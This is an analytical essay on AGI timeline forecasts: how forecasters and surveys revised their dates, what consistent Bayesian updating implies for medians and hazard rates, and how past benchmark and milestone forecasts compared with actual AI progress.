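Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, is one of the few people to have given repeated dates for transformative AI itself. Her median was about 2050 in 2020 and about 2040 in August 2022. In the November 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo, she put the automation of remote jobs 13 years away, or around 2036, which is another four years earlier but for a different milestone. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". This suggests that she takes very early dates far more seriously than she did in 2022, but it isn't a median date, because it is unclear from "naively" how far she believes the implication. She also called for much more and better concrete evidence.

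A commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking his numbers more carefully, he decided he was close to Lifland on both the automated coder, for which Lifland's median was then mid-2030, and AI that matches top experts. He added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. People who worry about AI don't always accept the earliest forecasts. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers Anthropic's prediction unlikely to come true.

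In 2022, Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years, according to TechBullion. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) lists a later forecast of 10% by 2026 and 50% by 2041, which both outlets date to January 2026. That date is probably a mistake for January 2023, since a 10% chance by 2026 makes more sense as a forecast made three years ahead than as one made when the year had just begun. If so, Samotsvety's probability of AGI by the early 2040s rose from about a third to a half within a few months of ChatGPT's release. These figures don't show whether its forecast has changed since then.

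### A comparison of people who forecast repeatedly

In spring 2026, a forecaster posted a chart of repeated AGI forecasts on the forum LessWrong to see whether others had changed direction at the same times as Kokotajlo and Lifland. Each person included had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty, and had defined AGI as something close to AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The chart also includes the Metaculus community.

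In 2023 and 2024, most of those forecasters moved their dates earlier, but Tamay Besiroglu did not. In 2025, most moved theirs later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier, including the chart's author.

Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, gives an independent account in HotNews.ro. He says many people lengthened their timelines in 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance was and how much real-world inertia would delay its effects.

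The chart's author applied definitions loosely. Some people had changed their own definition between forecasts, and it is debatable whether a superhuman coder should count as AGI. The author also rounded every forecast to one of four dates (2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026) and sometimes had to guess how wide a person's range was. Rounding can hide a change of direction within a period, but it can't easily turn a later date into an earlier one. The loose definitions are a bigger problem, because switching to an easier milestone looks the same on the chart as expecting the original milestone sooner.

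The result for early 2026 also covers only people who changed their forecast. It leaves out anyone who looked at the same evidence and kept the same date, and people may be more likely to publish a changed forecast than an unchanged one.

These forecasters also did not reach their conclusions independently. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Redwood Research's post about Anthropic before it was published, and in August Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he estimated how quickly AI's help to programmers was growing. They also rely heavily on the same METR measurements. Ten people moving in the same direction in the same quarter may therefore amount to only two or three independent judgements. Their agreement is still good evidence that in 2026 opinion in this circle shifted towards earlier dates, after a year of mostly shifting towards later ones.

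## How a consistent forecaster's dates should move over time

Between the summer of 2022 and December 2024, AI Impacts' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2042 in two large steps. These steps alone are not a good reason to expect a third in the same direction, because extrapolating them gives an implausible result. The date moved by about 7.5 years per calendar year. At that rate, it would reach the present at the end of 2026, when researchers would be giving even odds that HLMI already existed.

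Past revisions are a reason to expect more only if forecasters react to news too slowly. A forecaster is consistent if her probabilities add up and she reacts to news the way she now thinks she should. Her forecast already includes the progress she foresees, so she can't expect her probability of transformative AI by a given year to rise. But she can, and often should, expect her median date to move.

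### The rule for probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and a research group will announce the result of an important experiment next year. She thinks the experiment has a 25% chance of success, which would raise her probability to 60%. If it fails, she will go down to 20%. On average, her probability next year will be

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

which is what she says today. The same holds for any event and any news. Call today's probability p. News of type 1 has a chance q₁ and would move her to p₁, news of type 2 has a chance q₂ and would move her to p₂, and so on through every possibility. If the event happens, it happens together with exactly one of these types of news, so its total chance is

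p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

The right-hand side is also the expected value of her future probability, which proves the rule. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) call this rule the martingale property in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* and use it to test whether people's forecasts are consistent.

A consistent forecaster can predict the direction of her next revision, though many people take the rule to mean that she can't. The forecaster above is 75% sure that hers will be downward, but that revision would be smaller than the upward one she would otherwise make. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how worried people will feel once they see advanced AI up close, and argues that they should be worried accordingly now. To explain the rule, Carlsmith imagines someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election. She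 is 99% sure that her confidence will rise by one point and 1% sure that it will collapse.

Long runs of revisions in one direction can also be consistent. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) describes a forecaster who gave Macron a 60% chance of winning the 2022 French election months beforehand. She should expect most later evidence to favour him, because she thinks he will probably win and evidence usually favours the eventual winner. If good news would raise her forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, good news has to be twice as likely as bad, so she may well raise her forecast several times in a row.

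Forecasts move in one direction especially smoothly when the question has a deadline. A comment under the blog post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a bet that a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. The chance starts at about 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61%, 57% and 52% over the next three days and reaches 0% on the tenth, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" should fall in the same way during any year that brings neither AGI nor other relevant news.

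The rule does limit how likely she can think a large rise is. As Carlsmith points out, she can never give more than a 1 in x chance that her probability will be multiplied by x. If she gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, she can give at most a 50% chance that she will ever say 20%, and at most a 20% chance that she will ever say 50%. Otherwise, the average of her possible future forecasts would be above 10% even if her probability fell to zero in every other case. The median superforecaster of 2022 gave AGI about a 1% chance by 2030. To be consistent, someone with that forecast had to be at least 90% sure that their probability would never reach 10%.

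All this concerns what a forecaster in 2023 could expect her 2026 forecast to be. People in 2026 can still predict what she would say now, because they have seen the news since 2023. Once the experiment in the first example has succeeded, we know that a consistent forecaster should be at 60%, even if her last published number is 30%.

### Why medians don't follow the rule

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2060. Her median date is 2060. Next year she will find out which date is right. Her median then has a 40% chance of moving to 2030 and a 60% chance of staying at 2060, so her expected median next year is 2048, twelve years earlier than today's.

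If she instead gives 2030 a 60% chance, her median is 2030, and the expected median after the news is 2042, twelve years later. She is consistent in both cases. Her probability of arrival by 2030 will change to 0% or 100%, and the average of these outcomes, weighted by her probabilities, is the probability she started with. The median doesn't average out in the same way because it depends only on when her cumulative probability reaches 50%. In this example, raising the probability of 2030 from 49% to 51% would make the median thirty years earlier.

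So a consistent forecaster could expect her median to move earlier, but only if her probability curve has a particular shape, such as one with nearly half the probability on a few early years. Anyone who argues from past revisions would have to show that forecasters have curves like that.

The mean date, the average over all possible arrival years, does follow the rule. But it is rarely useful, because even a 1% chance that AGI never arrives makes the mean infinite.

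### What happens when a milestone fails to arrive

AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. This is close to a constant hazard rate (the same chance of arrival every year). With a median 24 years away, a constant rate gives

1 − 2^(−4/24) = 10.9% by 2027

It also gives 2031 as the year the probability reaches 20%, as does Adamczewski's repeat of the calculation. The hazard rate is about 2.8% a year.

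Suppose three years pass without HLMI and without any other news. If the hazard rate is constant, those three years don't change how much longer the wait is likely to be, just as a die that hasn't shown a zero for a week is no more likely to show one tomorrow. The median wait is still 24 years, now counted from 2026, so the median date moves from 2047 to 2050.

We can check this against the rule. In 2023 there was an 8.3% chance that HLMI would arrive within three years, in which case the probability of arrival by 2047 would become 100%. Without an arrival, it falls from 50% to 45.5%. The average is

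0.083 × 100% + 0.917 × 45.5% = 50%

Her probability therefore averages out, while her median moves three years later in the roughly 92% of cases in which HLMI hasn't arrived.

If someone with this forecast still says 2047 in 2026, she now expects faster progress than she did before. Her date is 21 years away, when with no news it would still be 24, so her hazard rate has risen by about a seventh. The same correction makes the change in the latest AI Impacts result slightly larger. With no news, the 2023 date would have moved to about 2048 after fourteen months. It moved to 2042 instead, a shift of about six years rather than five.

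Much depends on the assumption that the hazard rate is constant. Many forecasters think that HLMI is very unlikely this year and much more likely fifteen years from now, when computers will be cheaper and researchers will have learned more. For them, the early years carried little probability, and getting through those years without an arrival is hardly news. One simple way to describe such curves is

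chance of arrival within t years = 1 − 2^(−(t/24)^k)

All the distributions have a median 24 years away. The hazard rate is constant when k is 1, rises over time when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1.

| Hazard rate | k | Chance by 2027 | Shift of the median after three years without arrival or other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.75 | 16.5% | 7 years later |
| Constant | 1 | 10.9% | 3 years later |
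| Rising | 1.5 | 4.6% | 8 months later |
| Rising in proportion to time | 2 | 1.9% | 2 months later |

If a forecaster's hazard rate rises in proportion to time, their median should therefore stay close to 2047 when there is no news. The rows differ in their 10% point, so a 50% date alone isn't enough to work out how that date should move.

As the median date approaches, the effect becomes large for every forecaster. If that date passes without an arrival, half of the original probability is gone, and the new median is the old 75% date. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for the automated coder had a median of November 2027 and a 90% date of April 2030, which puts his 75% date around the end of 2028. If November 2027 passed without an automated coder or any other news, his median would move about a year later, and it would be unfair to call this a change of mind.

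Metaculus may provide a real example. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a forum post probably from 2023, reports that the site's median for weakly general AI was a little over two years away. In July 2026 it was August 2028, again about two years away. With a constant hazard rate and a median of 2.2 years, there is nearly a 40% chance of waiting three years without an arrival, so the repeated delay isn't good evidence that the forecasters were foolish. (It also isn't good evidence that they were right, since the outdated conditions of that question may have held it up.)

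### Testing for too much or too little revision

Because the rule is about averages, a single revision can't break it. Augenblick and Rabin's test applies the rule to a collection of forecasts. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability p, with the fall in her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Uncertainty is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when she is certain either way. For a consistent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

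The proof takes one line of algebra. If p is today's probability and p′ tomorrow's, then

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

She already knows 2p − 1 today, and the expected value of p − p′ is zero by the rule. The expected difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is therefore zero at every step, and so is the expected sum of these differences over all steps.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads is 25% at first, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin shows tails, the probability drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it shows heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

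Forecasters should change their minds because they are learning something. A forecaster who keeps making large revisions without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, or forgetting what she knew before. If she instead becomes very confident while hardly changing her forecast, she is probably underreacting or noticing only the evidence that suits her.

Take an invented forecaster who gives "AGI by 2030" 10%, then 20%, then 35%. Her movement is

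0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0325

Her uncertainty rises by 0.1375, from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, when it should fall on average. This does not prove she is inconsistent. Suppose she thought all along that AGI by 2030 required two breakthroughs, the first with a 50% chance and the next with a 57% chance (four in seven), and that AGI by 2030 would have only a 35% chance even if both happened. Multiplying these gives the 10% she started with. The table lists the possible outcomes.

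| Her forecasts | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10%, 20%, 0% | 21.4% | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| 10%, 20%, 35% | 28.6% | 0.0325 | −0.1375 | +0.17 |

The differences add up to zero when weighted by their probabilities. The forecaster is consistent, but she got the outcome in the last row, which had a more than one-in-four chance. An observer who knows only that outcome sees two revisions in the same direction and may suspect a trend.

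A single forecaster can fail the test, but only if her forecasts move far more than the invented forecaster's did. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that for a consistent forecaster who starts at 10%, total movement would exceed 1.64, about fifty times the invented forecaster's, less than 5% of the time. Their usual version of the test pools many people and events. They recommend it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take more than ninety forecasters like her, each forecasting something different.

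The AI Futures Project gave a similar answer when a reader asked whether another year of data would make it less uncertain about when the automated coder would arrive. It said its uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise, particularly if progress was slower than expected, because the probability would then be spread over more years.

The test also requires probabilities for a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a forecaster reports only the expected value of some quantity, any series of reports could be very likely even if she is consistent. Judging whether her revisions are too large also requires knowing how uncertain she was. A list of dates like 2060, 2047 and 2042 has the same problem, so it can't show by itself that anyone has revised too much.

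The 18-year shift in the AI Impacts median date does look less dramatic when converted to probabilities, and it can be a fairly ordinary change of opinion. If we assume constant hazard rates for the 2022 and 2023 curves, the chance of HLMI by 2042 rose from about 31% in 2022 to 42% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. By the 1 in x limit, a consistent forecaster who said 31% in 2022 could have put the chance that she would one day say 50% as high as about 60%, though she would have put it much lower if she expected little news.

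### Whether people revise AI forecasts predictably

Real forecasters aren't perfectly consistent, and the argument for expecting further moves in the same direction depends on that. Carlsmith's essay is about the risk of an AI catastrophe, not arrival dates, but the mistake it describes could affect both. People may expect AI to be much better soon but still base their estimates only on the AI they can see. When the better system arrives, it feels real for the first time, and they revise their estimates even though they had predicted it.

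Carlsmith reports doing this himself. In April 2023 he opened a paper in which 25 artificial characters lived in a small simulated town, and he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such characters were coming, and he hadn't doubted it.

His second example comes from a report on AI risk, in which he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the necessary AI systems existing by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% if the systems are built. When he imagined facing machines that outperform people at science and strategy, he expected to be far more than 8% worried, so he concluded that the 5% was too low.

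Anyone can check a timeline forecast for consistency. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 gave AGI a 15% chance by 2035. She also thought it 70% likely that by 2026 AI agents would complete software tasks that take a person several days, and she would have raised her AGI forecast to 40% if that happened. Her 2023 forecast should then have been at least 0.7 × 40% = 28%. If she waited until 2026 to raise it, an observer could have predicted the revision.

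There are exceptions. Carlsmith mentions people who are afraid of flying and know that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because they have no reason to trust the later one. The same applies to someone who expects to get carried away by the next impressive AI demonstration. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more evidence by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

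General research on how people respond to evidence only partly supports this argument. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were presumably strong evidence. If researchers reacted too little to them in 2023, they would have had some revising left to do in 2024, which fits the AI Impacts dates moving by thirteen years and then by another five. But the second move would also fit if researchers reacted fully in 2023 and then saw another year of good systems.

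Anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a number already in mind, would have a similar effect. It should matter less in the AI Impacts surveys, where respondents are mostly new each time, although they may know the published date from the previous round.

There is also evidence that forecasters tend to revise their probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and 64% of the volunteers showed some excess movement. Reacting slowly to news would have produced too little movement. Careless answers could explain some of the excess, but the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it.

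*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests slow reaction more directly, on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If forecasters react slowly, a rise today should make a rise tomorrow more likely. In most cases it made a rise less likely, probably because small random changes cancelled out the next day. Only the questions with the most forecasts tended slightly to keep moving in the same direction. For those, the correlation between one day's change and the next was about 0.1, and it was gone after two days. The post doesn't separate out questions about AI, and a delay of a day or two differs from a delay of several years, so this is weak evidence about AI timelines.

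A forecaster's past revisions can look like strong evidence that they react slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the 2020 report behind Ajeya Cotra's first median of about 2050. The report estimated how much computation AGI would need and when the industry could afford it. According to the post, the report's premises were impressively correct, but its conclusion was twenty years too late (relative to what people now expect, since AGI hasn't arrived). If one faulty step caused the error, correcting it gradually would move the forecast earlier several times, but once the correction was complete, there would be no reason to expect another move.

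The number of people who moved their dates earlier also overstates the evidence, because forecasters react to the same news. Augenblick and Rabin allow for this in their margins of error by treating forecasts of the same event as related, and they had 291 events. Nearly all timeline forecasts are about one event or a few closely related ones, so extra forecasters add little evidence.

Survey averages also don't behave like one person's beliefs, even when every respondent is consistent. Consider again the three respondents with medians 5, 10 and 200 years away, whose averaged curve reaches 50% after 13.5 years. If three years pass without an arrival or other news, each respondent still has the same remaining time, so a new survey again gives 13.5 years, and the date has moved three years later. A single forecaster who had adopted the averaged curve as her own would now give less weight to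 the 5-year view, because three years without an arrival make it less credible. Her remaining time would rise to about 17.5 years, which moves her date seven years later.

A repeated survey doesn't give less weight to people whose early forecasts failed, so its date moves later more slowly than a consistent forecaster's would. Without news, a 2026 repeat of the 2023 survey would therefore probably give a date slightly earlier than 2050. If it gave 2047 again, that would still suggest faster progress, but less clearly than if one person had repeated that date.

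The revisions of 2025 are the clearest evidence against a lasting trend towards earlier dates. If forecasters consistently underestimated progress, their dates should have moved earlier that year too, but most of the named forecasters moved theirs later. Between April and December 2025, eight months without an arrival could have moved a median later by about eight months if the hazard rate was constant, and by less if it was rising. Lifland's median moved later by about two years, so most of that shift had some other cause, and in 2026 he moved it earlier again. This looks more like a response to mixed news than a gradual shift towards a date that others could have predicted.

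A proper test for drift in AI forecasts would track the probabilities the same people give for milestones arriving by fixed years, using many milestones that don't all depend on the same news. If the forecasters are consistent, the changes in their probabilities should average zero, provided the average includes milestones that have already arrived. Leaving those out would make even consistent forecasts seem to drift later, as with the die that hasn't yet shown a zero. Augenblick and Rabin expect this simple average to detect a steady drift towards one outcome better than their own test, which can't detect any error in revisions that start from 50%. Forecasts of AGI alone won't provide enough cases, but forecasts of benchmark scores and other nearer milestones might.

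## How earlier forecasts of nearer milestones turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but the people who made it also predicted when AI would manage simpler tasks, and it has already managed some of them. If it did so much earlier than predicted, the later dates probably need revising too. Since 2022, AI has mostly done better than forecasters expected on exams, maths and coding, while the results for robots, public opinion and whole scenarios are more mixed. How far the early successes should move the 2047 date depends on why they came early, and different explanations can lead to dates ten years apart.

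### Tasks from the AI Impacts surveys

In 2023, Grace and colleagues collected about 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. In the combined forecasts, all but six of the tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, in less than a year, get AI to do it, so a task could be feasible before anyone had demonstrated it.

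| Task | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | about 2027 (2022 survey), 2025 (2023 survey) | Met in 2023 or 2024 |
| Fine-tune a language model | 2028 or earlier | Probably met by the end of 2025 |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 or earlier | Probably met by late 2026 |
| Imitate a new song by a particular artist | 2028 or earlier | Unclear |

According to 80,000 Hours, AI may have met the condition for Python code in 2023 and definitely had by 2024. The 2022 respondents had expected this to take about five years, but it took one or two. Under the survey's definition, the task was probably feasible even earlier, perhaps already at the time of the survey.

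A strict judge could object that the question describes a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models were trained on thousands of sorting programs, so they have not been tested under those conditions.

Nobody seems to have published a verdict on the other three tasks, so their outcomes in the table are inferences. For fine-tuning, respondents considered a system that gets a one-sentence request, downloads an open language model and trains it further until it scores better on some benchmark. A set of machine-learning problems called RE-Bench includes a similar task, fine-tuning the older model GPT-2. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best AI score on RE-Bench reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, where 1 is the level of human experts. (That score covers only five of the seven problems, possibly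 not including GPT-2.)

An AI must build the whole payment site, from front end to secure payment, with no human help after the initial specification. The coding agents of late 2026 can very likely do this, but success on small programming jobs doesn't prove it. The song milestone, which Grace and colleagues also put at 2028 or earlier, requires an imitation that experienced listeners can't tell from a real new song by an artist such as Taylor Swift. Only a blind listening test could settle that, and a company that ran one might face legal action from the artist.

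These four tasks are also a small selection, chosen for convenience. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged all 32 tasks from the first AI Impacts survey. Levermore estimated that respondents had expected AI to achieve about 9 of them by then, and found that it had achieved 10, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the task happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.19. They would have got 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.26 if they had expected every task to take that much less time. In an edited version of the post, Levermore changed the verdict on two tasks, which raises the researchers' score to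 0.21.

The 2016 forecasts were therefore about right on average, but partly because errors cancelled out. AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Levermore published this result in March 2023. That October, researchers gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that was 13 years earlier than the one given in 2022, so the long-term forecast shifted even though the near-term forecasts had been about right on average.

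The task forecasts from 2022 look worse. A reader commenting on Levermore's post complains that respondents put several tasks five years away when ChatGPT could do them within months, and did the same for at least one task that AI had clearly done already. The survey's design may partly explain this, because AI Impacts kept all the tasks from 2016, whether or not AI had already done them. If a task is already done, a few very late dates can push the average years into the future, even if most respondents know that it's done.

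There is also some evidence that the 2016 dates were too early. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the surveys, and for 15 of them, later respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents did. Some of that delay is just the passage of time, as with any milestone that hasn't arrived.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a better test, because its participants gave probabilities for outcomes that anyone can look up. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. For four AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to the actual outcomes. The MATH benchmark consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

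| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A good forecaster will sometimes see things happen that she gave a 10% chance. Four such surprises in the same direction are more suspicious, though how suspicious depends on how closely the outcomes are related. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same improvement in language models helped with all four. On the most forgiving assumption, that the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four equals that of the least likely one. That was 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters, who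 were badly surprised even by this measure.

The experts did better on AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual participants in both groups were no more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

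Participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times the amount these machines actually captured. Adjusting the participants' forecasts towards faster progress seems justified for AI benchmarks, but it would be wrong to do so for every technology.

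### Two forecasts by the LEAP panel

The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, but they made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made theirs afterward and still underestimated progress.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. The institute took this as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

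The small number of problems may make this less dramatic than it sounds. According to a comment below the institute's post, there were only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The commenter argues that this adds only two to the combined total, which suggests that AI capabilities advanced less than individual models' scores imply.

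Luck could also have helped. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would get at least five out of 15 right in about one attempt in twenty, and several companies' models are tested. But the experts should have allowed for that too, because they were forecasting the best score.

The second case is METR's time horizon, here the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. In the spring of 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert surveyed expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

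The forecast could still be right, because the record of 3 hours and 6 minutes is below the forecast's 3.4 hours. But that would require the record to rise by no more than 18 minutes in more than seven months, after it more than doubled in one step. That step doesn't mean that AI improved that much in three weeks, since METR's chart changes only when it adds a new model.

The experts' longer forecast looks more doubtful. They gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and from 3.4 to 8 hours each takes a little over one doubling, but the experts expected the first to take about eight months and the second three or four years. Medians from separate questions don't have to fit together perfectly, but these still imply an abrupt slowdown. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

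### People who expected fast progress

Forecasters who expect AGI soon have a mixed record as well. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI's progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, or not at all, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Question | When people answered | Forecast | Outcome |
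|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
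| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The starting scores for three of the benchmarks include results that OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024, months before releasing it. Some people had answered with lower scores in mind.)

This group was close on three of the five benchmarks, counting SWE-bench Verified, where it was somewhat too optimistic. It underestimated progress on the other two and greatly underestimated revenue. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many people assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion.

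They expected public concern about AI to grow much faster than it did. They may have misjudged AI's effect on ordinary life, or people may just worry more about other things. But revenue suggests that companies and consumers adopted AI faster in 2025 than even these enthusiasts expected.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's month-by-month scenario, is a more demanding test because it makes so many detailed predictions. In August 2026 the group graded the scenario and found that AI was advancing at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted speed, depending on which measures are used and how they are combined. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes sixteen months. If the group's range held from the scenario's publication in April 2025 onward, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029, rather than in early 2028 as the scenario predicted.

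That is probably too simple, because AI speeds up AI research in the story. If the speed-up starts late, everything after it may slip by more than the early months suggest. The group's estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers was also further behind than its other measures, partly because the group now thinks AI helped less in 2025 than it had believed.

The scenario's qualitative predictions for mid-2026 were graded as less accurate than those for the beginning of the year. Its chapter on automated coding in early 2026 was close to what happened. It also had China merging its AI projects and prioritizing computing power by the middle of the year, which apparently had not happened, and it gave the leading company better security than OpenAI and Anthropic had. The largest error was on public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. The group chose the measures and did the grading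 itself, so an outsider might get a different percentage. Still, a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast was wrong by less than a third by its author's own count, and it erred in the opposite direction from the LEAP experts.

Company leaders have a worse reputation, although their forecasts are hard to score. 80,000 Hours says they have historically been too optimistic, but also among the most accurate about recent progress. It summarizes their view in January 2025 as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, that alone won't prove them wrong, since they gave a 75% chance that it wouldn't. Their definitions of AGI are also loose enough that some of them could claim success anyway.

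Around 2023, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was roughly 2025. That also proved too early, although this may be partly because the question's conditions were outdated.

### From early milestones to the final date

Suppose that in 2023 researchers expected AI to reach a set of milestones in four years, and it took two. They also forecast HLMI for 2047, 24 years away. One can correct that date by scaling, which assumes that everything takes half as long as expected, or by shifting, which assumes that everything comes two years earlier than expected.

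| Expected in 2023 | Half the wait | Two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2025 | 2025 |
| 2033 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 2047 | 2035 | 2045 |

Both methods fit the milestones in the first row perfectly, but they give HLMI dates ten years apart. We can't tell from the arithmetic which is right, because that depends on why the milestones came early.

Scaling is right if researchers misjudged the speed of progress and that speed continues. Shifting is right if AI got a single boost, for example because companies suddenly spent much more money or because a method worked better than expected, and progress then returned to the pace that researchers had in mind. If AI advances twice as fast as expected for d years and at the expected pace after that, it gains one year for each year of double speed:

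date of HLMI = 2047 − d

If progress runs at double speed for only 2 years, the forecast date is 2045, and if it does so for the full 12 years needed to get there at that speed, the date is 2035. Any date in between is possible, depending on how long the faster progress lasts. A milestone reached in 2025 is little evidence of how long that will be.

A third possibility is that most milestones arrive early but HLMI arrives late. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it can't arrive until the slowest area is finished. Suppose a researcher in 2023 expected AI to master all desk work by 2040 and all physical work by 2047. If desk work then goes twice as fast as she expected, it is finished around 2032. If physical work takes a quarter longer, it is finished in 2053, and HLMI arrives six years later than she forecast, even though most of her milestones came early. (AI that has mastered desk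 work might speed up robotics, which would bring the HLMI date forward again.) Slow areas hardly matter for the automated coder, so early successes in coding are much better evidence about that milestone than about HLMI.

How strongly the early successes suggest that HLMI is close depends on how much more likely they were if it is. Assuming a constant chance of arrival every year, the 2023 median of 2047 implies a 29% chance of HLMI by 2035, or odds of about 0.41 to 1. If the successes were three times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't, the odds triple to 1.24 to 1, which is a 55% chance. The chance rises to 38% if they were one and a half times as likely, and stays at 29% if they were equally likely either way.

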